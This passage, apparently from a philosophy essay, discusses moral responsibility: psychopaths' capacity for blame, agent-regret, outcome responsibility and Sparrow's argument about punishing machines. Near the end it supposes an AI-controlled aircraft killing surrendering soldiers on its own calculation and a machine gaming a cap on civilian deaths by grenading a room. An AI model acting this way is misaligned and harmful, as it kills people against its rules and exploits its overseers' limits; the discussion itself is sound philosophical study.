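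The dead are a problem for the comparison because they cannot respond. Macnamara accepts that they are not suitable people to blame, and suggests that blaming them seems appropriate because it correctly represents the ill will they showed while alive. But then blame can get something important right even when no reply is possible. If Victor showed the widow the same ill will that an ordinary swindler would have, blaming him would get that right too. The communication argument can therefore exempt him only if he is incapable of ill will. Michael McKenna addresses this problem directly in his version of the argument, claiming that blaming someone without moral competence always misrepresents him as having shown ill will of the relevant kind.

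### Contempt without moral understanding

Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert think that Victor did show the widow enough ill will to deserve her resentment. For them, it is enough that his act expressed a judgement about what counts as a reason. Victor has no concept of moral standing, so he did not decide that hers mattered less than a sports car. But he knew that she would lose her savings, and he judged that this was no reason to leave them alone. The widow has good reason to object to that judgement, however little of her objection he understands.

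Talbert strengthens the case by comparing two agents who knowingly injure someone to get what they want. Suppose that Leonard, an ordinary swindler, robs another widow in the same way. Unlike Victor, Leonard could have seen how badly he was treating her, but he was thinking about the car and did not consider it. Both men knew what would happen to their victims and had the same motive. The only difference is that Leonard had a capacity he did not use, and Talbert does not think an unused capacity can make it appropriate to resent one man but not the other.

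These philosophers can also explain what blame is for when the wrongdoer will never be sorry. Smith regards it as a protest against the claim, implicit in the wrong, that the victim does not matter. The protest mainly seeks acknowledgement from the wrongdoer, but acknowledgement from others can count too, which is why, on her account, we can blame slaveholders who died long ago. Talbert thinks a person may protest simply to affirm her own standing. Macnamara answers that someone's purpose in blaming can differ from the function of blame, just as a stapler is still for fastening papers when somebody uses it to hold a door open. Both accounts could therefore be true, but it doesn't follow that blame goes wrong when it serves only as a protest. The widow might have good reason to protest even if she knew exactly what Victor was like.

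### Whether a psychopath can be cruel

Dana Nelkin denies that an agent like Victor can show contempt. Her argument, as Talbert presents it, depends on the difference between disrespect and a mere lack of respect. She borrows Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops, which can judge only what tastes good and what would help it eat more of it. If Psychlops ate a man, its behaviour would imply that his death did not matter, but the creature is too simple for malice. Nelkin thinks that Victor, though clever, may be no more capable of ill will than Psychlops, because he is equally unable to see other people's interests as reasons.

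Watson himself did not draw that conclusion. He pointed out that psychopaths live among other people as colleagues, competitors and relatives, and that some of them set out to thwart others or enjoy causing pain. That makes them much more like ordinary wrongdoers than like Psychlops.

Nelkin's other argument compares cruelty with kindness. She imagines a psychopath who likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing other people have a good time. He might even enjoy causing their pleasure. She thinks we would not call him kind, because he does nothing for anyone else's sake, and that by the same reasoning a psychopath who enjoys causing pain is not cruel. Talbert replies that she has made her man needlessly seedy. He asks us to imagine someone who loves poetry, opera and good wine, and who delights in providing them for others. We might not call this man kind either, but he is amiable, and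 something like gratitude towards him would be appropriate. We don't stop being grateful to a stranger who helped us when we learn that he enjoyed doing it.

Nelkin concedes that she is unsure what in cruelty would correspond to doing something for another person's sake, which weakens the parallel. A man who torments a cat because he likes the noise it makes seems cruel, even if he is unable to believe that cats matter morally. Victor is a less clear case. He took no interest in the widow's suffering, so "callous" would suit him better than "cruel".

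Talbert also asks what someone who feels resentment must be thinking. If she need only think that another person has deliberately and unjustifiably mistreated her, her thought is true of Victor. If she must also think, for instance, that the other person could have recognised the moral case against what he did, her thought is false of Victor, but Talbert thinks a closely related feeling would still fit him and that having it would be very like blaming him.

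His last objection is the most troublesome for Nelkin. She distinguishes morally competent wrongdoers by a kind of indifference in which a person is aware of a moral consideration and still does not care. But Leonard was not aware of any. If blame depends on knowingly rejecting morality, then the capacity to understand it is not enough, and Leonard escapes blame along with Victor, as would many ordinary people who do wrong without thinking.

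Nelkin's best reply is probably to fall back on the fairness argument. Leonard had an opportunity to see what was wrong with his plan and Victor had none, and that difference does not depend on what either man's act expressed. This shows why it would be unfair to treat the two men alike, but it gives up her claim that Victor's attitude to the widow was better than Leonard's.

### Watson and Shoemaker between the two sides

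Watson thinks psychopaths are cruel but not accountable. They reflect on what they do and endorse it, so their cruelty is attributable to them. But they lack the capacity for mutual recognition, so it makes no sense to hold them to moral demands. Shoemaker likewise thinks psychopaths can merit disdain without being accountable.

In 2011 Shoemaker argued that psychopaths' emotional deficiencies make them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they therefore lack criminal responsibility. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that this argument either equivocates or conflicts with the evidence about psychopaths. One ambiguous word is "insensitive", which can mean either unaware of a reason or aware of it but unmoved. Being unaware might excuse psychopaths, if they really are unaware, but people normally blame wrongdoers for being unmoved.

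Shoemaker (2018) later approached the question through humour in *Cruel Jokes and Normative Competence*. A good comic insult can amuse its target, while a cruel one may only give her a reason to be angry, so responding well requires some sense of both what is funny and what slights someone. He surveys psychological impairments that seem to make people less open to criticism for how they respond, and concludes that being open to moral criticism requires a specifically moral competence. Ramirez also exempts psychopaths from moral responsibility, but holds that their choices can express contemptible values and that hatred or scorn may be a fitting response.

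Some version of this middle position seems right about Victor. It explains why contempt for him is appropriate and why there is something futile about telling him he ought to be ashamed. The remaining disagreement with Talbert is fairly narrow, since both sides can allow the widow to despise Victor and warn her friends about him. They differ over whether she can properly demand that he recognise what he did, and his inability to do so does seem to matter there.

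### What psychologists have found

Victor is a philosopher's invention, and real psychopaths may or may not be like him. For years the main evidence that they are came from the psychologist James Blair, who used a test designed for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Passing the test is a sign that someone has reached the second rung of the ladder, the ability to tell a moral wrong from a broken convention.

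In 1995 Blair gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The psychopaths did not draw the distinction. Unexpectedly, they said that breaking a convention would be wrong whatever anyone in authority said, just as hurting somebody would be. When explaining why an act was wrong, they tended to cite the rules, whereas other people mentioned the victim. Blair suspected that they saw all rules as conventions but condemned everything to seem reformed. Brink thinks it more natural to conclude that they treated conventions as moral rules. If Blair was right about their motives, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed.

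Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that motive in a study of 109 prisoners, published in 2012. They gave the prisoners a list of offences, told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to identify that half, so the prisoners could not condemn everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did.

Levy argues that the new format changed the task. Blair had asked people for their own judgements, whereas these prisoners had to say what most people would think. An anthropologist can do that for a society whose morality she does not share. Telling the prisoners that the list was divided equally also made the task easier. Intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, and those who scored higher on the emotional part of the checklist did worse. Levy concludes that psychopaths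 may know how other people use moral language without believing the judgements themselves. He predicts that, if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to impress anybody, they would deny that some moral demands apply to them.

Other experiments have not settled the matter. Brink cites evidence that psychopaths rank crimes by seriousness much as everyone else does, from cruel murders down to petty dishonesty. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes later tests of prisoners' automatic reactions to words. Prisoners low in psychopathy reacted negatively to words such as "murder" in under a second. In those high in psychopathy this reaction was weak or absent, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Despite his part in the 2012 study, Sinnott-Armstrong now argues that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate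 them. The reaction is hard to fake, but it is not clear that someone needs it to understand why murder is wrong, since Brink's colour-blind driver also lacks the normal reaction to a red light and still knows to stop.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy correlates only weakly with moral judgement, at between 0.1 and 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 would mean that psychopathy accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. If psychopaths were generally blind to morality, we would expect a strong relationship, so these results offer little support for that view. However, many of the studies used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, which are better evidence of what people choose than of how well they understand the choice.

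The diagnosis may be part of the problem. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argues in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) that research has not supported the usual claims about psychopaths, including the claim that they have no conscience. The psychologists Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke, whom Ramirez discusses, complain that the checklist ties psychopathy too closely to crime. Someone could also score zero on its items for lack of remorse, shallow emotion and callousness and still reach 34 out of 40, well above the threshold. A group of prisoners with high scores could therefore include some who are not much like Frank or Victor. Even specialists can repeat parts of the popular image without evidence. Sinnott-Armstrong calls psychopaths famously articulate, but when a reader questioned this, he replied that he had never seen evidence that they were especially articulate.

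### If psychopaths understand more than philosophers assumed

These findings do not refute either side of the philosophical dispute. Even if no human being is as blind to morality as Victor, he might still be exempt from responsibility if he existed. But films and newspaper reports about real criminals may strongly influence people's intuitions about him, which is another reason not to rely on those intuitions.

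Brink concludes that there is no good evidence that real psychopaths are unable to recognise wrongdoing, so they would lose that excuse. A lack of empathy may make it harder for them to learn what is wrong, but many people find it harder than others to behave well, and this usually does not excuse them. Psychopaths might still have an excuse if they recognise that an act is wrong but cannot stop themselves. They are impulsive and often take serious risks for trivial rewards. Yet Brink notes that they can often behave well with new acquaintances and when they know somebody is watching. This suggests that they have at least some control, though he thinks the question needs more evidence.

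Baxter reaches the opposite conclusion without relying on Blair's experiments, which he also distrusts. He argues that psychopaths' emotional deficits prevent them from seeing other people as valuable, so they cannot recognise reasons that come from other people's needs and interests. On this view, a psychopath could pass every test of whether he knows the rules and still be unable to reach the third rung. Baxter exempts the psychopath from responsibility only for failing to act on those reasons, not for neglecting reasons he could recognise, such as those that concern his own welfare.

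Levy would also reduce the blame for psychopaths who had moral knowledge. He argues that they have difficulty with mental time travel, the ability to revisit one's past and imagine one's future, and that without it they cannot understand what makes a person valuable. At most, then, they can intend the sort of harm that one might do to an animal that is not a person. This is hard to reconcile with the skill of a good swindler. Victor got the money by exploiting the widow's plans for it and her sympathy for a man facing an operation, which required some idea of how people look ahead. He may have understood what her future meant to her and not cared.

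For real psychopaths, the evidence so far seems to favour partial responsibility over a complete exemption. Most of the tests concern the second rung, where psychopaths do fairly well, and nobody has shown that they are unable to reach the third. Even if Levy's prediction came true, it would not settle the question, because a psychopath with nothing to gain by lying might say that he did not see why the widow's loss should concern him, and Leonard, who could be brought to see it, might say the same.

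## What it means to bear the consequences of one's actions

Facing the consequences of one's actions can mean being punished and made to repay the victim, or it can mean thinking about the person one harmed. Victor, the swindler with no moral sense, could go to prison for taking the widow's savings, and he would hate it there. A court could also sell the sports car and give her the money. He would then have faced the consequences in the first sense, but people who knew him might still say he never had, because he never gave the widow another thought.

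To say that an agent can bear the consequences may mean any of four things:

1. Sanctions can reach the agent and take something it has. A retired general lies in a permanent coma, and his government strips him of his knighthood for having ordered the shooting of prisoners. He has lost something, but he will never know it, and the knighthood is no use to the prisoners' families.
2. The agent suffers from the loss. A man with advanced dementia is in prison for an assault, and begs every night to go home. He can't remember the assault, doesn't believe the people who tell him about it, and has no money to give the victim.
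3. The agent connects the outcome to its deed and lives with it. Suppose that Hart's drunken captain, the only survivor of his ship, had swum to an island that no other ship ever visited. No court could reach him, nobody could reproach him, and he could do nothing for the families, but he would know that he had drowned everyone else aboard.
4. The agent can repair or pay for the harm. A driver wakes in hospital with no memory of the crash in which she broke a cyclist's leg. Her insurers pay him in full. The crash has cost her nothing, and she thinks of it as something she has heard about rather than something she did.

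The cases do not separate the abilities completely. The man with dementia can suffer from a sanction only if it reaches him, so he has the first ability as well as the second. The driver can also be sanctioned, although nobody has reason to sanction her if she was not at fault.

Some of these burdens can pass to other people. An insurer can pay for a broken leg and a father can pay for a broken window, but neither can take over the memory of having caused the damage. Gardner points out that an insurer who pays for storm damage is not answering for a wrong. A person can also be responsible for an outcome without having to carry any particular burden. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Vallentyne treats it as a further moral question whether someone whose choice led to a bad result must compensate the victim, face punishment or bear the cost.

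Living with what one did is the hardest of the four to describe, and it seems to be what people mean when they call somebody mature.

### The lorry driver

In his essay *Moral Luck*, reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced what he called agent-regret with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about the accident can regret it by thinking how much better things would have been otherwise, but the driver regrets it as something he did. Even a passenger in the cab will not feel the same, unless he thinks he could have prevented the accident himself.

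Williams thought that people would try to comfort the driver, and would be right to. They would tell him it was not his fault and try to help him see the accident more as a spectator would. But they would have some doubts about a driver who came to see it that way too easily.

The driver may also try to make amends. Williams suggested testing whether an offer to pay expresses agent-regret by asking if the person would still feel uneasy knowing that the victim would receive money from an insurance policy whose premiums someone else had already paid. If he wouldn't, he sees the harm as a cost that had to fall on someone and could fairly fall on him. That is a sensible attitude to a dented bumper, but a man who felt that way about a dead child would fail to see what sort of loss it was. The driver might want to do something for the parents even though he knew that neither he nor an insurer could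 compensate them.

The driver's feeling may not make sense. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, calls it a peculiar sentiment because we expect something like self-reproach from the driver even if he was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Reproach normally implies that somebody did something wrong, and this driver knows he didn't.

Williams accepted that such feelings could become irrational and self-punishing, but he thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to have them. Much of what people do is unintended, and he doubted that they could disown all of it and still see themselves as agents. He mentioned Oedipus, who unknowingly killed his father. In Sophocles' last play, Oedipus says that he did not do it, though by then he has blinded himself and is living in exile.

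*Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (Gardner, 2001) distinguishes obligations to try from obligations to succeed, which may help explain what the lorry driver regrets. A duty to take care not to injure anyone is an obligation to try, while a duty simply not to injure anyone is an obligation to succeed. A drunk driver fulfils the second duty if all the pedestrians happen to stay on the pavement, and a man who spends all day wrapping a friend in cotton wool breaches it if the friend turns out to be allergic to cotton wool. Gardner was explaining how the law can impose liability without fault. If some moral obligations are also obligations to succeed, the lorry driver has failed to meet one, and his self-reproach is about a real failure. Someone who doubts that such moral obligations exist can still accept that the driver's main thought, that he killed a child, is true.

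### Two drivers with bad brakes

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, considers two truck drivers who, unlike Williams's driver, have done something wrong. Both have put off having their brakes checked, which makes an accident ten per cent more likely. One kills a child who runs out in front of him, and the other gets home safely.

Wolf holds that two equally negligent drivers deserve equal blame, even if only one of them causes an accident. People tend to blame that driver more, but she thinks the explanations for this do not justify it. Negligence that does no harm usually goes unnoticed. A terrible accident makes people suspect that the driver was very careless, and anger and grief make them want somebody to blame.

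She does not conclude that the drivers should feel the same. In her story, the first driver has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and wants to do something for the child's family. The second reads about the accident in the newspaper, makes an appointment to have his own brakes fixed and drives off in his truck that day. Neither reaction seems wrong. We would be appalled if the first driver had reacted like the second, and we might worry about the second driver's mental health if he had reacted like the first. It would be no better if they both felt something in between.

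Wolf then supposes that the first driver talks himself out of any special guilt. He admits that he should have had the brakes checked, but reasons that thousands of people are just as negligent every day and that he is no more a murderer than they are. This may all be true, and he may even blame himself as much as he deserves. But Wolf is disturbed that the driver thinks the child's death has so little to do with him, as if only what he willed were part of him.

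According to Wolf, he lacks a virtue that has no name. People who have it expect to answer for what they do, and when their actions cause harm, they take responsibility for more of it than an impartial observer would assign to them. They offer to pay for a vase they have broken even if it is unclear whether they were at fault. When they learn they have unwittingly hurt somebody, they apologise rather than get defensive. Like other virtues, this one can be taken too far.

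Wolf gives two reasons for calling this a virtue. One is that it resembles generosity, since the person gives more than justice requires. Generosity can't be the whole explanation, because a bystander who offered to pay for the vase would be generous too, but his offer would be slightly puzzling. We expect the offer from the person who broke it. Her other reason concerns what she calls psychic health. People constantly affect one another by accident, and she thinks someone who judged himself and others by intentions alone would live less fully among them.

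She admits that this second reason is less clearly a moral one, and a driver who slept soundly might reply that his psychic health was fine. The child's parents would have a stronger complaint, that he was treating their daughter's death as an event in their lives but not in his.

Praising people for taking on more than their share of responsibility is risky. In *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, Mason (2023) mentions the familiar worry that preconceptions about gender, race and class distort our views about what people like us should be, and so affect who is inclined to take responsibility. Women in an office who apologise for mistakes that the men shrug off may be showing Wolf's virtue, or their colleagues may simply have trained them to expect the blame. Wolf's condition that the virtue requires taking the right amount of responsibility, towards the right person, therefore matters a good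 deal in practice.

### Being responsible and taking responsibility

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, David Enoch (2011) describes the driver's position differently. He thinks Williams was right that agent-regret is often appropriate but wrong about what follows from that. Enoch distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. He argues that people could have the power to make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for something they were not responsible for before, such as the conduct of their child or their country, or the unforeseen results of their own acts.

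Promising is a more familiar power of this kind. The man who watched the football had no duty to drive his neighbour to hospital until he gave himself one by promising. Similarly, the lorry driver may not be responsible for the child's death until he takes responsibility for it. Enoch thinks people sometimes have a duty to take responsibility, so we could criticise a driver who refused. That would explain what is wrong with Wolf's detached driver without implying that his bad luck made him more blameworthy.

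The power to take responsibility must have limits, or anybody could become responsible for anything. Enoch's examples are "penumbral", like the partly shaded edge of a shadow, because they lie at the edge of a person's agency, close to what he does but not fully under his control. A vase that a stranger broke is too far from the bystander's agency, which may be why the bystander's offer to take responsibility seems odd.

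Taking responsibility can mean several things. In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. When the five-year-old boy broke the window, his parents could assume an obligation by telling the neighbour they would have it repaired, and fulfil it by paying the glazier. They did not have to accept fault, and perhaps they weren't at fault. A politician who announces that he takes full responsibility for a failed policy and then carries on as before may have done no more than accept fault.

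### Taking the rough with the smooth

Tony Honoré, an Oxford lawyer who had written a book on causation with Hart, thought people have less responsibility to take on voluntarily, because they are already responsible for how their actions turn out, whether or not they are at fault. He called this outcome responsibility. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, Honoré (1998) argues that acting always partly means taking a chance. A competent motorist who sets out from Oxford for Glasgow will probably arrive, but that depends on the roads, the other drivers and luck. People take the credit when things turn out well, even if luck had a lot to do with it, so Honoré thinks they have to take "the rough with the smooth" and can't disown the results when things turn out badly.

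This is less severe than it may sound, because he separates responsibility from moral blame and legal liability. Someone who unavoidably trips a passer-by ought to apologise and help him up, but often doesn't have to do anything more.

Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, places bearing the consequences of one's actions between merely causing something and being to blame for it. In an example she takes from the political philosopher David Miller, a man lights a bonfire with all reasonable precautions, but it sets fire to his neighbour's shed. He took a reasonable gamble and lost, so he should pay for the shed although he isn't to blame. But not every unlucky result comes from a gamble. Zellentin imagines a woman in a vintage dress waiting at the traffic lights, who looks so much like a driver's long-lost love that he causes an accident. She took no gamble, because nobody could have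 expected her to consider that possibility.

According to Zellentin, Honoré thought a system of this kind was fair if it was impartial, reciprocal and, over time, beneficial. An invented example illustrates the last condition. Joan mends china for her neighbours. She charges £10 for each piece she mends, but if she breaks one she gets no fee and pays £40 to replace it. She takes on 20 pieces a year and, despite all her care, usually breaks two. In an ordinary year she therefore earns £180, pays £80 and is £100 better off. If she broke five in a bad year, she would earn £150, pay £200 and lose £50. She can hardly complain, since the same arrangement lets her keep the profits of the good years.

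Colin does the same work on the same terms and is just as careful, but his hands shake and he breaks three pieces in ten. In an ordinary year he earns £140 from 14 successes and pays £240 for six breakages, so he loses £100. To avoid a loss, he would have to break no more than one piece in five. He bears the consequences of bad luck in return for credit he seldom gets.

Honoré's principle applies to nearly everything people do. Colin could give up mending china, but he can't give up carrying cups, parking cars and talking to people. If he is unlucky or clumsy in most of what he does, he will have more to apologise and pay for over his life than other people, through no fault of his own.

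One of Honoré's replies to this objection is that people can't be sure in advance whether they will gain or lose. That might lead someone to accept the system before he knew how clumsy he was, but Colin has known for years.

Another reply is that even those who lose gain some protection, because other people are responsible for the harm they do to them. How much this helps depends on the amounts involved. Suppose that Colin's neighbours accidentally break £150 worth of his belongings in an average year. If everyone pays for accidents, the neighbours replace his things and he loses only the £100 from the china. If nobody pays and nobody earns fees, he loses £150, so he is £50 better off with the system. But if the neighbours break only £60 worth, he is £40 better off without it. Honoré's reply works for some people who lose more often than they win, but not for all.

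Honoré's last reply is that people who often fail still want others to treat them as responsible, because their sense of who they are comes largely from what they have done. If none of it counted as theirs, they would have to think of themselves as objects to which things happen. Honoré also tells of Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. When the authorities first detained Havel, he wrote what he thought was a cleverly worded letter asking for his release. They let him go and used the letter to discredit him. He spent years explaining the mistake away and accepted full responsibility for it only when he was in detention again. He described this as recovering the continuity of his self.

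The story shows persuasively how accepting responsibility can help someone, but Havel chose to accept it. Zellentin reports an objection from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who asks why one person's wish to be seen as fully competent should justify a general practice of holding people responsible when their abilities are limited. Colin may want his neighbours to trust him with their china and still think it unfair that he is always the one who pays.

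Zellentin tries to do without that wish. She borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that each person has a range of things he can normally rely on himself to do, such as walking or laying a table. If he drops a glass while laying the table, the breakage is his doing, because he was still using his abilities when they failed. It would not be his doing if he dropped the glass because of a seizure, since his abilities would then be suspended. People know when they act that their abilities sometimes fail. This explains well why a broken glass can be someone's doing without being his fault, but it does not show that Colin's share of the costs is fair.

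*No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams, 2014) starts instead from people's need to rely on one another. This need seems a firmer basis for modest demands. Joan's and Colin's customers need to know that whoever breaks a plate will tell them, whether or not that person makes money over the year. The need to rely on one another gives less support to charging Colin the full £40 every time. If he keeps losing money, his neighbours might reasonably share the cost and still expect him to admit what he broke.

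### Weber on maturity

Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* is the clearest example of defining maturity by whether a person answers for the results of his actions. Weber, a German sociologist, first gave it as a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919, during a revolution. He contrasted an ethic of conviction, in which a person does what he believes is right and leaves the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, in which a person holds that he must answer for the foreseeable results of what he does.

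Weber's example of someone who follows an ethic of conviction was a revolutionary trade unionist. Proof that his action will strengthen his opponents and set back the workers he wants to help makes no impression on him. If the action turns out badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity or the will of God. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility allows in advance for ordinary human failings. He does not think he is entitled to shift the results he could foresee from his own actions onto other people.

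The contrast was especially sharp for Weber because he thought politics always involves force. A politician with good aims may have to use dangerous means, and nobody can guarantee that good will come only from good. Weber admired the mature person, young or old, who really feels responsible for the consequences but still reaches a point where he says, like Luther, that he can do no other. He thought someone with a true calling for politics needed both conviction and this sense of responsibility, so he did not regard conviction as childish.

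Weber's standard is narrower than those of Williams and Honoré because it covers only what a person could foresee. Williams's lorry driver could meet it and still feel dreadful. But it is also more demanding, because it applies before the act. Weber wanted politicians to consider the deaths they might cause while deciding what to do, whereas the driver feels agent-regret only after the child has died.

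### A condition of responsibility or a virtue

Weber criticised people who ignored the results of their actions, and did not exempt them as one might exempt a child. Similarly, we are appalled when Wolf's detached driver says that the death he caused has little to do with him, but it would make no sense to be appalled if a toddler said it. We hold it against a person when he refuses to answer for results, so he must already be fit for responsibility when he refuses.

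That shows only that he need not actually live with what he did. He might still need to be able to, just as the man with the football match needed to be able to care about his neighbour even though he didn't. Parthemore and Whitby, in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, define a moral agent as someone who can answer for what he does and whom others can hold to account for it, which they say is not yet true of newborn babies. On their definition, a moral agent must be able to take responsibility, whereas for Wolf taking it is something that good moral agents do.

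But a person can be responsible for an action without being able to take responsibility for it afterward. Suppose a woman has such severe amnesia that she forgets everything within ten minutes. She loses her temper and says something to her sister that she knows will hurt. Her sister can properly be angry, because the woman understood what she was saying and could have kept quiet. An hour later, it would be pointless, and perhaps cruel, to demand an apology for something she can't remember and may not believe she said. She is still responsible for the insult, even though she has forgotten it.

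It is harder to hold someone responsible if he cannot connect outcomes with his actions even while he is acting. A man who throws a stone and sees his neighbour's window break, but never grasps that the stone broke it, could not have taken the neighbour into account, so he is not fit for blame. This is because he doesn't understand what he is doing, and a theory that requires understanding and control would exempt him without a separate requirement about consequences. Responsibility seems strictly to require only that an agent can see, when it decides, that what follows will be its own doing.

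If Enoch is right that taking responsibility is like promising, then taking responsibility probably depends on moral understanding too. A child who says "I promise" without knowing what a promise is has not bound himself to anything. If the five-year-old boy says he takes responsibility for the window but doesn't understand that he would owe the neighbour anything, he is only repeating what he has heard adults say. His parents can encourage him to say it as practice, long before it would be fair to hold him to it.

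The other forms of bearing consequences do not seem to be general conditions of fitness for responsibility either. Being out of reach or unable to pay the families does not make the captain on his island any less to blame. It is a separate question whether an agent could be responsible if no punishment could ever hurt it and it could never feel the guilt it deserved.

Willingness to answer for results is still an excellent reason to trust someone, especially with power or other people's belongings. If Joan hid the broken pieces, her neighbours would be wise to take their china elsewhere, even if she rarely broke anything. They would also be entitled to be angry with her, which they would not be if hiding the pieces showed that she was unfit to be held morally responsible.

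## Whether a responsible agent must be punishable

A court could have imprisoned Hart's captain if a ship had brought him home from his island. An agent that no punishment could hurt, even if it were in custody, is a harder case. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that such an agent could not be morally responsible for anything.

Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and signalled that they want to surrender. The machine has not mistaken them for anyone else or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or it was avenging other robots. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine.

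He thinks it would be unfair to try the programmers if they took proper care, because a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control. It would also be unfair to try the commanding officer for a choice that the machine made for itself. That leaves the machine, and the case against trying it has four premises:

1. To be morally responsible for a wrong is to be a fit object of blame, and therefore of punishment.
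2. Nothing is a fit object of punishment unless we can at least imagine punishing it.
3. Harsh treatment is punishment only if its object suffers from it, in a way that we find morally compelling.
4. Machines do not suffer in that way.

Sparrow holds that machines are not morally responsible. They are in much the same position as child soldiers, who decide for themselves whom to shoot but cannot fully answer for it. He also holds that fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using such machines as weapons would be wrong.

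Sparrow imagines docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he doubts that they would be punishment if the robot "suffered" only in the sense that its gears were dry or it couldn't play chess online. To test whether its suffering is "morally compelling", he asks how we would feel if we punished the robot for a bombing and then discovered that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. If the suffering were real, we would think we had done the robot a serious wrong and owed it something. A robot that people could punish would therefore have moral claims on them, as a person does.

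Sparrow believes that machines will never suffer like this, but his argument relies only on the claim that they won't in the foreseeable future. The other three premises are more general, and together they would exempt from responsibility anything that could not suffer, however well it understood what it was doing.

### Blame without punishment

Blame does not always justify punishment. The woman who missed her hospital appointment can blame the neighbour who stayed in to watch the football, but neither she nor anyone else has the right to punish him. Sparrow might count her reproaches as a mild punishment, much as Wallace counts scolding as a sanction.

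That makes the first premise more plausible and the third less so, because a person can be reproached without being hurt by it. Carlsson's *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* describes a group of bullies who compete to find the best way to humiliate their victim. When the victim angrily protests, the winner feels proud and his friends admire him. The winner is obviously to blame, even though the protest has not made him suffer at all.

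Sparrow's answer to cases of this kind is that we need not be able to punish a wrongdoer in fact, as long as we can imagine doing so, and we can easily imagine the bully feeling ashamed on another day. But it is not clear how large a change in the agent we may imagine. Suppose that a pharmacist's mistake permanently removes a woman's ability to suffer. A month later she poisons her business partner to get his share of the firm, understanding perfectly well why it is wrong. It would be very odd if the pharmacist's mistake meant that she was not responsible. One could reply that she is still a fit object of punishment, because we can imagine her without the effects of the drug. But we can also imagine a robot with whatever it would need in order to suffer, as Sparrow himself does. If imagining such a change is enough, the robot is a fit object of punishment too. If it isn't enough, Sparrow's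 view implies that the woman is not responsible for the poisoning.

If a person who could no longer suffer soon stopped understanding why suffering matters, as someone might object, she would be exempt because she no longer understood what she was doing. Her inability to suffer would matter only as the cause of that loss of understanding.

### What punishment requires of the person punished

Sparrow assumes that the most plausible theories of punishment require the offender to suffer, though he concedes in a note that theories aimed at reform may not. *Punishing Robots*, an anonymous reply to Sparrow, argues that only one of the usual purposes of punishment requires suffering.

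*The Retributive Sentiments* (2020) describes the popular view that justice is not done until culpable wrongdoers have suffered in proportion to their wrongdoing. If the purpose of punishment is retribution in this sense, punishing an agent that cannot suffer would not achieve it.

Deterrence is different, because a threat can work on anything that has goals and can tell when they are in danger. *Punishing Robots* imagines a machine ordered to clear a house of armed men. It is told that if it kills anyone unarmed, there is a 90 per cent chance that its commanders will declare the mission a failure. Killing a bystander would then leave it with at most a 10 per cent chance of success. Suppose a gunman is hiding behind a bystander, and the machine calculates that it has a 40 per cent chance of completing the mission without hurting her. It will spare her, since 40 is better than 10. If the chance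 were only 5 per cent, it would shoot through her. The machine need not feel anything to respond to the threat much as Victor the swindler would have responded to the thought of the police.

The paper admits that a machine might exploit such orders. For example, a machine allowed to kill at most three unarmed people in total might enter a house with four rooms and three civilians in each. It might clear three rooms without hurting anyone, then throw grenades into the fourth because it still had its whole allowance.

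Deterring other people doesn't strictly require anyone to suffer either. A government could deter thieves by filming actors in a pretend prison, as long as nobody found out. Deterrence also doesn't require a responsible agent, since a dog will stay off the sofa for fear of a shout. Incapacitation, which means making the offender unable to offend again, requires neither suffering nor a responsible agent, since a commander can switch off a robot and a zoo can lock up a tiger.

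If reform only means making an offender safer, it seems easy with a machine, because engineers can retrain it, or withdraw it for good if they can't. Reform can also mean moral education, in which an offender comes to see why the act was wrong. Rewriting a burglar's values while he slept would make him safer without teaching him anything. Some philosophers instead defend punishment as a way of communicating condemnation, which also seems to require an offender who can understand it. It is less clear why communicating condemnation requires making the offender suffer. A judge could condemn a burglar in a speech and let him go home, and anyone who thinks that wouldn't be enough probably wants something besides communication.

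So suffering is essential only to retribution, while education and condemnation depend on understanding. Sparrow's best defence is that retribution is the core of punishment, because retribution explains why we must punish only people who deserve it. If deterrence were all that mattered, a judge could rightly jail an innocent man whenever that would frighten enough criminals. This is a good reason to let desert limit whom we punish, but it doesn't show that everyone who deserves blame must be able to suffer.

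*Punishing Robots* goes further and doubts that retribution has much value by itself. Countries often give it up for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito. From this, the paper argues that saving soldiers' lives matters more than being able to make a guilty weapon suffer. The example also shows that blame doesn't have to lead to punishment, because the Allies could spare the emperor without deciding that he was blameless.

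### A robot with something like guilt

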